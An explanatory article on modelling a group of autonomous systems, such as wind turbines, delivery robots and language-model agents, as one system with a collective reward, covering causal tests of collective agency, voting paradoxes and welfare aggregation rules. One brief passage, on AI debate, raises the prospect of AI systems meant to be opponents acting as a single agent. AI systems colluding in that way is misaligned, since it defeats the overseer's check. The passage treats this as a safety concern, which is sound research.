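# Modelling a group of autonomous systems as one system with a collective reward

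## What it means to treat several autonomous systems as one

An autonomous system is a machine or program that observes part of its surroundings and chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. Examples include a wind turbine controller, a warehouse robot and a program that books travel. When several such systems work in the same surroundings, each one's performance usually depends on the others, even if nobody designed them as a team. Engineers and economists often handle this dependence by treating the group as a single system. Each autonomous system becomes a *member* (or subsystem) of it, and one number, the *collective reward*, measures how good the group's overall result is.

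Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a class of methods by which a system improves a sequence of decisions through trial and error. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent receives observations from an environment and chooses actions using its *policy*, the rule that maps its observations so far to its next action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86.

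A language-model agent is an agent whose policy is a large language model. It reads and writes text, and other software may carry out what it writes as a command. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024; revised September 2026), a book-length survey, describes training methods that treat the prompt as the observation and the complete response as the action.

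In a group of agents, the *joint action* is the combination of all members' actions at one moment, and the *joint policy* is the combination of all their policies. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), as in most of the field, the joint action determines what happens next and the reward that the whole team receives. An *equilibrium* is a joint policy from which no member can gain by changing only its own policy.

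### Two turbines in a row

Suppose two wind turbines stand one behind the other. A turbine draws energy from the wind and leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air. The upstream turbine can face the wind and run at full power, or it can turn slightly out of the wind, which reduces its output and pushes its wake to one side.

| Upstream turbine | Upstream output | Downstream output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
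| Runs at full | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Steers its wake away | 9 | 6 | 15 |

If the upstream turbine's reward is its own output, its best action is to run at full power, which gives it 10 units instead of 9. This reduces the downstream turbine's output by 2 units, which it can't recover because it already faces the wind. Running at full power is therefore an equilibrium, with a total output of 14. If the reward is instead the total output, the upstream turbine's best action is to steer, which raises the total to 15. Only the reward differs between the two cases, since the air, the machinery and the available actions are the same.

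Howland, Bas Quesada and colleagues (2022), in *Collective wind farm operation based on a predictive model increases utility-scale energy*, note that operators run utility-scale turbines to maximise individual output, and that wakes reduce such farms' yearly energy by 10–20%. On a farm in northwest India, they turned the leading turbine in a row of three by fixed angles. In a northerly wind, turning it 20 degrees one way raised the combined output of the three by 28.6%. Turning it 20 degrees the other way pushed the wake towards the turbines behind and cut the total by 5.1%. In a second experiment, over one winter, they alternated every 2.5 hours between standard control and a controller that picked the angles from a model of the airflow. For the wind directions of interest, the controller raised energy by 2.7% at wind speeds of 6 to 8 metres per second and by 1.0% over all speeds.

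In the 28.6% case, the leading turbine produced slightly more power when turned, apparently because of how the wind varied with height, so it did not have the loss described in the invented example. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (Su, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that loss more clearly, in a wind-tunnel test with three scaled-down turbines. Under the trained controller, the turbines produced about 10% more power in total than under the "greedy" policy, in which every turbine faces the wind. The upstream turbine produced less in most wind directions, but the two behind it more than made up the loss. An engineer who scored each turbine separately would probably have reported a fault in the upstream one.

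### The modelling step

The joint outcome, *x*, is everything the members did and everything that followed from it. Each of the *n* members starts with an *individual reward*, uᵢ(x), which measures only how well that member's own goal was met. The modeller replaces u₁, …, uₙ with one function, G(x). In the example, u₁ and u₂ are the two outputs and G is their sum.

The collective reward need not be a simple sum. *WFCRL* (Bizon Monroc, Bušić and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated wind farms for testing learning methods, also allows a reward for keeping the farm's output close to a target. Su and colleagues subtract from total power a penalty that grows with the angles to which the turbines turn, since large angles strain the structure. Such a penalty can change which option is better. If steering in the two-turbine farm carries a penalty of 2 units for wear, running at full power again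 gives the higher reward, 14 against 13. Wear is also a practical concern. *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) points out that wake steering significantly alters the fatigue loads on downstream turbines.

The joint outcome also extends over time. In the more realistic of the two simulators that Bizon Monroc and colleagues use, a change at one turbine takes time to reach the next. Suppose steering lowers the reward by 1 unit immediately and raises it by 2 units after *k* steps. With a discount factor γ, steering is worthwhile only if 2γᵏ is greater than 1. This allows delays of up to 68 steps for γ = 0.99, but only six for γ = 0.9. A modeller who discounts too steeply will therefore get the greedy policy, even with the farm's total as the reward.

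In the model, the individual members still do the observing and acting. Amato's formal version, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), consists of a set of members, the possible states of the world, the actions open to each member, the observations each may receive, the probabilities that link these, and a single reward function. The modeller then looks for the joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) with the highest expected G, where each πᵢ may use only member *i*'s own history of observations and actions. Because of this restriction, the best joint policy can score lower than a controller with access to every observation would.

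One controller can also be trained to run the whole group. Su and colleagues did this for three turbines, with a single policy that takes in all three turbine angles and the wind direction and sets all three turbines. This works for three, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of members. If each turbine has five possible angles, three turbines have 125 joint actions and ten have 9,765,625. A single controller also needs a fast and reliable connection to every turbine. Bizon Monroc and colleagues provide two versions of the same farm. In one, a single learner has all the measurements. In the other, each turbine is a member with local readings of wind speed and direction and the last setting sent to its machinery. The collective reward G can be identical in both versions, so choosing G does not determine how centralised the control should be.

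When a group is modelled as one system with a collective reward G, its members can still learn from rewards other than G. Giving every member G unchanged during training, called *shared reward*, is the simplest scheme, and Amato defines the cooperative branch of reinforcement learning by it. Even with a common G, some equilibria can be bad. If two robots can lift a table only together, both standing still is an equilibrium, because neither raises G by lifting alone.

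### Describing a group and building one

"Treating a group as one system" can mean describing an existing group as if it had a single goal, or building a group and giving it a single goal. These are easy to confuse, but they need different kinds of support.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ascribe collective agency to a group when viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. The members need not share an objective. Their examples include a market of buyers and sellers, and pollinating insects with flowering plants. They also analyse the actor-critic algorithm from machine learning. The actor picks actions that raise the reward the critic predicts, while the critic adjusts its predictions to match the rewards received. Neither part maximises the actual reward, but the algorithm as a whole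 behaves much as if it did. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that this is because a model with a single agent faithfully summarises the model with two.

The test must be able to fail. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that any behaviour is optimal for a reward function that never varies. A description based on such a function is never wrong, but only because it makes no informative predictions. "This farm maximises its total power" is more informative and can be wrong. For example, it wrongly predicts steering when each of the two turbines still has its own output as its reward.

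A designer starts with the behaviour wanted from the whole group and looks for local rules that will produce it, whereas the sciences of naturally occurring groups mostly work forward from local rules to the behaviour of the whole. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) call the designer's task an inverse problem. They take G, which they call "world utility", as given and ask which reward functions for the individual agents will lead to a high value of it. A designer's G is a specification, so it cannot be true or false, but it can be a poor choice, and the group can fail to achieve it.

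The two uses overlap in Wolpert and Tumer's example of an economy. One can declare the world utility, G, of a capitalist country to be its gross domestic product, averaged over time, though they note that this utility comes from outside the economy. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, by Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, likewise applies the term "collective intelligence" both to groups designed around a world utility and to natural groups studied in terms of one. Declaring GDP to be G only gives an observer a scale on which to score the economy. It does not change anyone's motives, and it gives no reason to expect the economy to maximise GDP. Governments can change some of those motives, and Wolpert and Tumer interpret anti-trust law as an attempt to do so. The designer of artificial agents has far more freedom, because there are no prior motives to work around.

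The reverse inference can also fail. Training every member on G does not guarantee a group that maximises G, since training may end with both robots standing beside the table. Whether the trained group acts like one agent pursuing G is again a question of description, which can be answered only by looking at its behaviour. Many groups of language-model agents are not trained on a collective reward at all. Amato observes that well-known systems such as AutoGen and MetaGPT split one task among several agents using a protocol that people designed by hand, and that the agents neither learn nor optimise a return. These agents share a task, but they have no collective reward until somebody specifies a number that rates the result.

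Both uses differ from an ordinary game, in which each member keeps its own payoff. The formal difference is small, since a Dec-POMDP is a partially observable stochastic game in which all members have the same reward function. But it matters in practice, because with separate payoffs there is often no best joint policy. For example, running at full gives the two turbines (10, 4) and steering gives (9, 6), so neither outcome is better for both. An analyst of the game looks for equilibria instead, and predicts running at full. Describing a group as one agent keeps the separate payoffs and adds a coarser summary of the game, which may or may not be accurate, whereas building a group as one agent replaces those payoffs with a shared reward.

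Whether anyone can replace the individual rewards is a factual question. A company that owns both turbines can score them by their total. If two rival companies own them and each sells its own electricity, the upstream owner loses 1 unit by steering, and no G that an analyst chooses will compensate for that loss.

### Sources of the methods, and the decisions to make

The methods come from three lines of work. Team theory, which Roy Radner and other economists developed from the 1950s on, deals with people who share one objective but have different information. At NASA's Ames Research Center, Wolpert and Tumer studied how to derive each member's reward from the world utility. The intended uses included satellite constellations and the routing of data packets. Cooperative reinforcement learning trains the members by trial and error on one joint reward. "Team reward", "global reward" and "world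 utility" all refer to the collective reward.

Anyone who models a group in this way has to make a series of decisions, roughly in this order:

1. Decide whether the group fits the model at all. Two turbines with one owner do; two with rival owners may not.
2. Choose what G counts, for instance power alone or power less wear.
3. Write down the *information structure*: which member has which information when it acts.
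4. Divide G among the members. This requires *credit assignment*, which means working out how much each member contributed. The downstream turbine's extra 2 units, for example, are the upstream turbine's doing.
5. Settle what to do about members that keep interests of their own. A payment might persuade the rival owner to steer.
6. Train the members together so that each can later act on its own observations. Groups of language-model agents need some methods of their own here.
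7. Test whether the group gains anything from acting as one, against an alternative that may spend as much computation.
8. Look for effects on people and rules that G leaves out.

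## Deciding whether a group can be modelled as one system

Jørgensen and colleagues turned their predictive criterion for collective agency into a formal test, which a modeller can use before treating a group as one system. A group counts as one agent when a simpler model that replaces the members with a single goal-directed agent predicts how the group responds to *interventions*. An intervention is a deliberate change to some part of the situation, such as adding a payment or disconnecting a machine.

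Deciding whether a group can be modelled as one system requires changing something and observing how the group responds. Suppose an engineer inspects the two-turbine farm and finds the upstream turbine steering its wake away from the downstream one. The controllers may be maximising total output, or an installer may have locked the upstream turbine at that angle. To find out, the engineer can shut down the downstream turbine and give the upstream controller time to adjust. Steering now reduces total output by 1 unit, so a system that maximises the total would stop steering.

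| What drives the upstream turbine | Both turbines running | Downstream turbine shut down |
|---|---|---|
| The farm's total output | Steers | Runs at full |
| Its own output | Runs at full | Runs at full |
| A locked angle | Steers | Steers |

Neither column separates all three explanations, but the two together do.

### The causal test

A *causal game* is a diagram of a situation with several decision-makers. It has a variable for each decision, chance event and payoff, with arrows from causes to effects. Jørgensen and colleagues use a version in which every variable also has a rule that determines its value. The rule for a decision is the member's policy. The rules can depend on one another, so a turbine's policy may change when the payoff for steering changes. An intervention fixes some of the rules. Members whose policies are not fixed then respond rationally to everything else, which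 usually means they settle into an equilibrium.

*Abstraction* means replacing a detailed causal model with a coarser one. The modeller decides which detailed variables correspond to each coarse variable and defines two translations, τ and ω. τ turns detailed outcomes into coarse ones, for example by combining two turbine angles into one setting of the farm. ω turns detailed interventions into coarse ones, so that "the downstream rotor is locked" becomes "the farm's second output is always zero".

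There are then two ways to predict the result of an intervention *y*. The modeller can apply *y* to the detailed model M, let the members settle and translate the outcome. Or the modeller can translate *y* first, apply it to the single-agent model M* and let that one agent choose. The coarse model is a valid abstraction if both routes give the same probabilities:

P(τ(V) | M, y) = P(V* | M*, ω(y))

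V stands for the outcomes in the detailed model and V* for those in the coarse one. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω can translate, and also when nobody intervenes. If there are several equilibria, each side is a set of probability distributions, and the two sets must match.

Two members with the same reward can still fail this test, because the result also depends on how they choose. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, each member picks 0 or 1. The reward is 1 if both pick 0, 2 if both pick 1, and 0 if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick (1, 1). But for two separate members, (0, 0) is also an equilibrium, because a member that switches alone lowers the reward from 1 to 0. The detailed model allows an outcome that the single-agent model excludes, so the abstraction fails. If each member instead chooses as though the other will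 adapt to its choice, both pick 1 and the single-agent model fits exactly.

### A pair that passes: the actor and the critic

The actor-critic algorithm does pass, as Jørgensen and colleagues prove for a one-step version. In that version, the actor chooses between two actions. The action determines the probability of reaching each of two states, and the state determines the probability of a reward.

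Suppose action A leads to the good state 30% of the time and action B 60% of the time. The chance of a reward is 0.8 in the good state and 0.2 in the bad one. An accurate critic predicts 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for A and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 for B, so the actor picks B. Swapping the rewards of the two states changes the critic's predictions to 0.62 for A and 0.44 for B, so the actor switches to A. A single agent that maximised the true reward would also pick B before the swap and A after it. The choices match for any probabilities, because an accurate critic's prediction equals the expected reward.

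An analyst who studies the two parts separately can miss this. Applying a standard graphical check for incentives to the two-part diagram suggests that neither part has an incentive to influence the state. Intuitively, the algorithm as a whole does have one, and the single-agent diagram shows why.

The proof assumes that the critic predicts perfectly, but a critic still in training does not. The single-agent model also has no variable for the critic, so it can't be used to predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic. If an engineer forced the critic to predict a high reward for A, the actor would pick A whatever the true reward was. Describing the system as one agent that pursues the reward is therefore accurate for changes to the states and the rewards, but not for changes inside the algorithm.

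### Empty claims and fixed policies

Any behaviour is optimal for a constant utility, so every group would pass if constant utilities were allowed. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the rest of the model. This excludes the locked turbine but not a turbine that changes its policy erratically, since erratic behaviour is also optimal for a constant utility. The modeller therefore also needs to write down G before intervening and keep it fixed afterwards.

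Proposition 16 shows that a group's combined decision is not a non-trivial agent if no member's policy responds to changes elsewhere in the system and the coarse model keeps all the information that feeds into the group's decision. For example, placing ten turbines with locked angles in the same field does not make them a non-trivial agent.

A policy here is the whole rule for choosing actions, not the action it produces. A turbine that always turns 20 degrees in a northerly wind changes its angle with the weather, but its policy stays the same. A neural network whose weights no longer change after training also has a fixed policy, so to test a group of such networks, the modeller has to make the intervention and then retrain them.

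The proposition doesn't settle the case where even one member of the group adapts, and Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first example of what a fuller theory would contain. They suggest using such results in AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate depends on the systems remaining opponents, so the overseer wants the single-agent model to fail.

### A simulated vote on pollution

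Most real groups will fit a single-agent model only approximately. Jørgensen and colleagues measured the fit in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The interventions lower a, the benefit a citizen gets from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might.

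The detailed model computes an equilibrium among all the citizens. The coarse model has only five agents, the countries, each with a utility of the same form but with its own A, B and D. In equilibrium, a country's pollution is A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to learn how changes to the citizens affect each country's A/B, then tested the predictions on 500 new interventions. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels without any intervention.

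| Voting rule | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule uses payments to make honest reporting each citizen's best choice, then maximises the sum of the reported utilities. That sum has the same form as the country's utility, so the country model is guaranteed to be exactly right. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the network. The median voting result is more informative, because a good fit was not guaranteed.

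Under the random dictator rule, each country draws one citizen at random and acts on that citizen's utility. The baseline's error is almost four times as high under this rule as under the others, which suggests that most of the error comes from the draw. A model that predicts a single pollution level can't match a random draw, however well it represents the country. The consistency condition compares whole probability distributions, so it would be a fairer standard for this rule than average error.

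The good result for median voting is also weaker evidence than it looks. The network uses the changes to all 1,000 citizens when it sets each country's A/B, and for any five pollution levels there are five values of A/B that produce them. A low error therefore shows only that the network can learn how pollution depends on the interventions, not that each country acts on stable preferences of its own. A stricter test would let a country's A/B depend only on changes to its own citizens, and compare the result with a network that predicts pollution directly, without any agents.

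A simulation like this can show that the test is workable and that it gives different results for different ways of combining the same citizens, but it can't show whether real countries are agents. Jørgensen and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and say they preferred simplicity to realism.

### Evidence from groups of language-model agents

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether the members are coordinated at all, which is a more basic property. Ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't see one another's guesses or know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. Identical strategies fail in this task. For example, if the sum is 20 too low and all ten agents raise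 their guesses by 5, the sum ends up 30 too high.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received personas, with details such as an occupation and personality traits. In the third, they also received an instruction to think about what other agents might do. He measured how well the current guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. After he corrected for time trends and small samples, the measure was around zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive in the third.

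To rule out coincidence, Riedl recalculated his measures on shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted the agents' records in time, so that each record kept its own pattern but no longer lined up with the others. If a measure stays as high after shuffling, coordination can't explain it.

The success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so a more coordinated group was not necessarily a more successful one. The evidence for individual groups was also weak. On another of Riedl's measures, only about 3.5% of the groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, although the combined result was very strong. These results all come from one guessing game. Still, the method needs only a log of what the members did, so it is easy to run before any interventions. Failing this check makes a group a poor candidate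 for a single-system model, but a coordinated group may pass without pursuing the G the modeller has in mind.

### Group agents and the discursive dilemma

Some philosophers think a group needs more than predictable behaviour to count as an agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their book *Group Agency* (2011), require it to have states that represent the world (beliefs), states that motivate action (desires), and a capacity to process both. The members need not share these beliefs or desires. The main argument that a group can have such states comes from a voting problem called the discursive dilemma or doctrinal paradox.

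In List's version, three judges decide a contract case. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts that there was a valid contract and a breach while rejecting the conclusion that the defendant is liable. The defendant is therefore liable if the court votes on the two premises and derives the verdict from them, but not if it votes on the verdict directly. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) point out that in such cases the court's choice of voting procedure determines the outcome.

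List and Pettit argue that a group that has to be consistent will sometimes adopt a position that most of its members reject, as the court does when it votes on the premises. The court's view on liability then can't be inferred from the judges' views on liability. According to the summary of their argument in *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, real groups in this position act as an agent would, in a way that keeps the group rational, and are therefore responsible for what they do.

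Designers of artificial groups face the same choice. Suppose three language-model agents review a software update, which should be released only if it works and is secure. With the votes in the table, the agents release the update if they vote on each check separately, but hold it back if they vote directly on whether to release it.

The result of the behavioural test also depends on the voting procedure. A model with one consistent judge correctly predicts a court that votes on premises, but it fails for a court that votes on verdicts and publishes the majority's view on each premise. If the second court publishes only its verdicts, an observer may never notice the inconsistency between the verdicts and the majority's views, because the test can only detect differences in the variables that the modeller includes.

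### Team reasoning

The theory of team reasoning, developed by Michael Bacharach and later by Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden, describes how the members of a group choose. In the game with rewards of 1 and 2, a member who reasons individually should pick 1 if the other will pick 1, and 0 if the other will pick 0. The other member is in the same position, so individual reasoning doesn't settle what either should pick. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" The answer is (1, 1), so each member picks 1.

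Gold and Sugden argue in "Collective Intentions and Team Agency" (2007) that this way of reasoning is what makes an action cooperative. They object that the core of rival accounts of shared intention would count every equilibrium as collectively intended. When each turbine is rewarded for its own output, running at full power is an equilibrium, but it would be odd to say the two turbines do this together.

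The main practical reason to ask how members reason is to predict their behaviour in new situations. Two robots that reason as a team should be able to lift an unfamiliar table, but two that learned by trial and error to lift one particular table may not, even if both pairs passed the same tests. The behavioural test is also very permissive, since flowers and their pollinators could pass it as one agent. Spiegel (2026) asks in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's group agents with an account, based on Michael Tomasello's work on human evolution, in which individuals synchronise their intentions.

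The behavioural test has two advantages: it can be applied by observing the group from outside, and it works on members that have no concept of a team, such as turbine controllers. Jørgensen and colleagues add that the philosophical accounts generally lack the formal tools to identify collective agents rigorously. Asking the members doesn't solve this, because a language-model agent can write "we should cooperate" without choosing its actions on that basis.

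Whether to use a single-system model should depend on how well it predicts the group's behaviour, because prediction is the model's purpose. How the members reason matters more when the group will face situations that nobody can test beforehand, or when someone has to assign responsibility for the result.

### Agents at several levels

A single-system model leaves out the members, but sometimes the modeller needs to represent both the group and its members. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, calls for a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, such as a company and its departments. His criterion, which resembles the behavioural test, is that a group is an agent if treating it as one is useful for predicting its behaviour. He wants the theory to use the same type of object at every level, represent goals and beliefs, and cover conflicts between levels. The Alignment of Complex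 Systems Research Group, of which Kulveit is a core member, compares this to a "vertical game theory". Ordinary game theory deals with agents at the same level, such as two rival companies. A vertical theory would also cover a company that competes with one of its own teams for the loyalty of the staff.

The causal test meets part of this demand. Both of its levels are causal models that contain agents and represent their goals as utilities. But the coarse model replaces the detailed one, so the two can't conflict. The test also describes groups that have reached an equilibrium, but Jørgensen and colleagues note that members that are still learning may cycle instead.

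A reviewer of Kulveit's post offered a toy model that helps explain the random dictator result. In this model, an observer may ascribe a goal to an agent only if the agent's choice is the single best one for some combination of beliefs and utility. Two players who each flip a coin can pass this test individually if each believes that the other's move depends on its own. They fail as a pair because a lottery between outcomes is never better than the best outcome in it. If both play fixed moves, they also pass as a pair.

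A group may also appear aligned with human interests under one model and misaligned under another. *A Phylogeny of Agents* gives the example of a company run entirely by AI systems, which an observer could describe as a market, as a system that predicts its surroundings or as a black box that maximises a utility. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that only 5 to 10 full-time researchers work in the field that includes these questions.

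### A procedure for the modeller

The following steps combine the causal test with the checks above.

1. Draw a provisional boundary. Include the systems whose actions change what the others should do. Two turbines 50 kilometres apart can each maximise their own output and thereby maximise the total, so modelling them together adds nothing. Treat anything with a fixed policy as part of the surroundings. A designer should also leave out any system whose reward somebody else controls.

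2. Write down G and at least two rival predictions. One rival is the game in which each member pursues its individual reward. The other is that the group will carry on as before.

3. Check the logs for coordination. Shuffle the members' records as Riedl did, and see whether predictions of the group's next result get worse.

4. Change the situation so that a different joint action becomes best for G, as when the engineer shuts down the downstream turbine. Give the members time to adapt, or train them again if their policies are fixed.

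5. Change one member's private gain and leave G as it was. For example, offer the upstream turbine's controller a bonus for its own output. The single-system model predicts no change in behaviour.

6. Start the group from several different joint policies. A single agent would reach the best value of G each time, whereas a group may get stuck at (0, 0).

7. Move the boundary and repeat. Add one system, then remove one, and keep the smallest group that predicts well. In the actor-critic case, a boundary around the actor alone gives an agent that pursues predicted reward. A boundary around both parts gives one that pursues the true reward.

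The modeller fits the model to some of the interventions and tests it on the rest. The modeller should drop the single-system model if its error on the test interventions is no lower than that of either rival, or if G needs a new definition after every intervention. A clear response to the private bonus is also a reason to drop it, since it means the members still act on their own interests. If the group fails only at step 6, the members may well share a goal, but they don't yet act as one agent. An analyst can then describe them as a team with several possible equilibria, and a designer can change the training and run the test again.

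## Choosing what the collective reward counts

The collective reward, G, has to be written down before an analyst tests a group or a designer builds one. They have to choose whose gains and losses to count, what unit to measure them in, what period to cover, how to combine them, and which drawbacks of acting together to subtract.

Suppose three delivery robots, each working for a different shop, use the same lift. The numbers below are each shop's profit in euros from an hour of deliveries. Robot 1 has the lift most of the time under outcome A, while the robots share it under outcome B.

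| Outcome | Shop 1 | Shop 2 | Shop 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

### Whose results, in what unit, over what period

A has the higher total only if shop 1 is on the list. Without shop 1, the totals are 2 for A and 7 for B. The robots are the members of the group, but the numbers are for the shops, because nobody needs a robot to make a profit for itself. The table leaves out other people who use the lift, so harm to them needs a separate check.

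If the list of systems can grow, the designer also has to choose between the total and the average. Adding a fourth robot that earns 2 euros raises B's total from 11 to 13 but lowers its average from 3.67 to 3.25. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that the total and the average always rank outcomes the same way when the list is fixed.

The unit matters just as much. Suppose shop 1 earns 2 euros per delivery and the others earn 1. Counted in deliveries, A is (5, 1, 1) and B is (2, 4, 3), so B now has the higher total, 9 against 7. Asking each member only to rank the outcomes avoids units, but Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting, shows that no rule for merging rankings can meet four reasonable-looking conditions at once. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies this to AI systems trained on several people's comparisons,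 and notes that designers usually don't state which condition they give up.

The period over which the reward is counted can also reverse the choice. If the robots take turns at having the lift, each hour looks like A, but after three hours each shop has earned 12 euros. Three hours of B give (12, 12, 9), which is worse for shop 3 and no better for the others. A designer who scores each hour separately and cares about the worst-off shop would reject taking turns, even though it is the better arrangement.

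Members may also discount the future at different rates. Suppose shop 1 uses a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, shop 2 uses 0.5, and they start with equal weights. After five hours, a euro counts as 0.59 for shop 1 and 0.03 for shop 2, so shop 1's results have about 19 times the weight of shop 2's. A reward that depends only on the current situation and action can't reproduce this shift, because the shift depends on how much time has passed. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) therefore argues for rewards that depend on history. A simpler fix is to use one discount factor for the whole group, but this overrides at least one member's preference.

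### Four rules for combining results

| Rule | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 11 | A |
| Weighted sum (weights 1, 2, 2) | 14 | 18 | B |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 | B |
| Product | 10 | 48 | B |

The sum counts a euro the same whoever gets it. The weighted sum lets the designer give some members more importance. Here, B scores higher than A once shops 2 and 3 each have more than 1.2 times the weight of shop 1. The minimum depends only on the worst-off member's reward, so (3, 3, 3) and (100, 100, 3) are equally good by that measure.

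The product depends on proportional changes, so doubling one shop's profit makes up for halving another's. Maximising it is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the profits, so an extra euro counts in inverse proportion to the shop's existing profit. Under A, a small gain for shop 2 counts ten times as much as the same gain for shop 1. Learning algorithms can use this kind of weighting directly. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a member's weight in the team's objective shrinks as its own expected return grows.

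Changing one shop's unit never affects the ranking by product, since it multiplies both products by the same number. But the ranking does depend on where zero is. If every shop has another 21 euros of income and the designer counts it, A's product is 31 × 22 × 22 = 15,004 and B's is 25 × 25 × 24 = 15,000, so A ranks higher. The rule fails with negative numbers, because two losses multiply to a positive number. A sensible zero is what each member would get without the group. If that is 1 euro each, A's gains are (9, 0, 0) and its product is 0.

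*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses a family of rules, the generalised p-means, that includes most of these as special or limiting cases. Each rule raises every result to the power p, takes the average, and then takes the p-th root. With p = 1 it is the ordinary average, near p = 0 it ranks outcomes as the product does, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. In the example, a small move away from the sum, from p = 1 to about p = 0.84, is enough to switch the choice from A to B.

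Data on the members can't determine which rule to use. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) first estimates what each party gains from a policy, which is a statistical problem, and then applies a rule chosen on normative grounds.

The rule also affects how well the group learns. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) describes training seven agents in CleanUp, a simulated world where agents earn reward by picking apples. The apples stop growing if no agent cleans the river, and an agent can't pick while it cleans. One group trained on the sum of the agents' returns and another on the sum of the logarithms of those returns, which corresponds to their product.

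The group trained on the product ended up with about 120 apples per episode, against about 40 for the group trained on the sum. Under the sum, only two of the seven agents learned to pick apples. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and near 1 when one member has nearly everything, was close to 0.8. (For comparison, it is 0.5 for outcome A and 0.06 for outcome B.)

The group trained on the sum did badly even when measured by the sum, so it hadn't found the best policy for its own objective. The result therefore doesn't show that the product is a better definition of the group's goal. Xu and colleagues suggest that each agent had trouble learning its own contribution because it received reward for other agents' apples whatever it did itself. They tested one environment, and they acknowledge that they haven't proved their modified algorithm keeps improving. Still,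 a designer who wants a high sum may do better by training on a different reward.

### Harsanyi's argument for the weighted sum

The best-known argument for one of these rules comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi was writing about societies, but *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) presents his result as one about any collective of rational agents and its members.

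The theorem has three premises:

1. Each member ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, meaning the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.
2. The group does the same with its own utility, G.
3. The group respects unanimity (the Pareto principle). If every member is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group. If at least one member prefers a prospect and nobody prefers the alternative, the group prefers it too.

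G must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with positive weights, plus a constant that does not affect any choice.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows why with a short argument, given here for two members. Each member's utility runs from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. An outcome has utility 0.6 for a member that is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. The group's utility, G, is a function of the two members' utilities, scaled so that G(0, 0) = 0 and G(1, 1) = 1.

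Now compare two coin tosses. One gives the members either (a, b) or (0, 0). The other gives them either (a, 0) or (0, b). In both, member 1 has an even chance of a and member 2 has an even chance of b, so neither member cares which toss takes place. By unanimity, the group doesn't care either. Since the group uses expected utility, this means

½ G(a, b) + ½ G(0, 0) = ½ G(a, 0) + ½ G(0, b)

and therefore G(a, b) = G(a, 0) + G(0, b).

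It remains to find G(a, 0). Member 1 is indifferent between a and a gamble with probability a of its best outcome. Member 2 gets 0 either way. So the group is indifferent too, and G(a, 0) = a × G(1, 0). The same reasoning gives G(0, b) = b × G(0, 1). Writing w₁ for G(1, 0) and w₂ for G(0, 1),

G(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b

The sketch assumes that any result for one member can occur alongside any result for the other. That is often false in engineering, where, for example, one turbine's output limits the next one's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that other proofs avoid the assumption, but then the weights may not be unique. In the extreme case, two members have identical utilities, and any split of their combined weight gives the same G.

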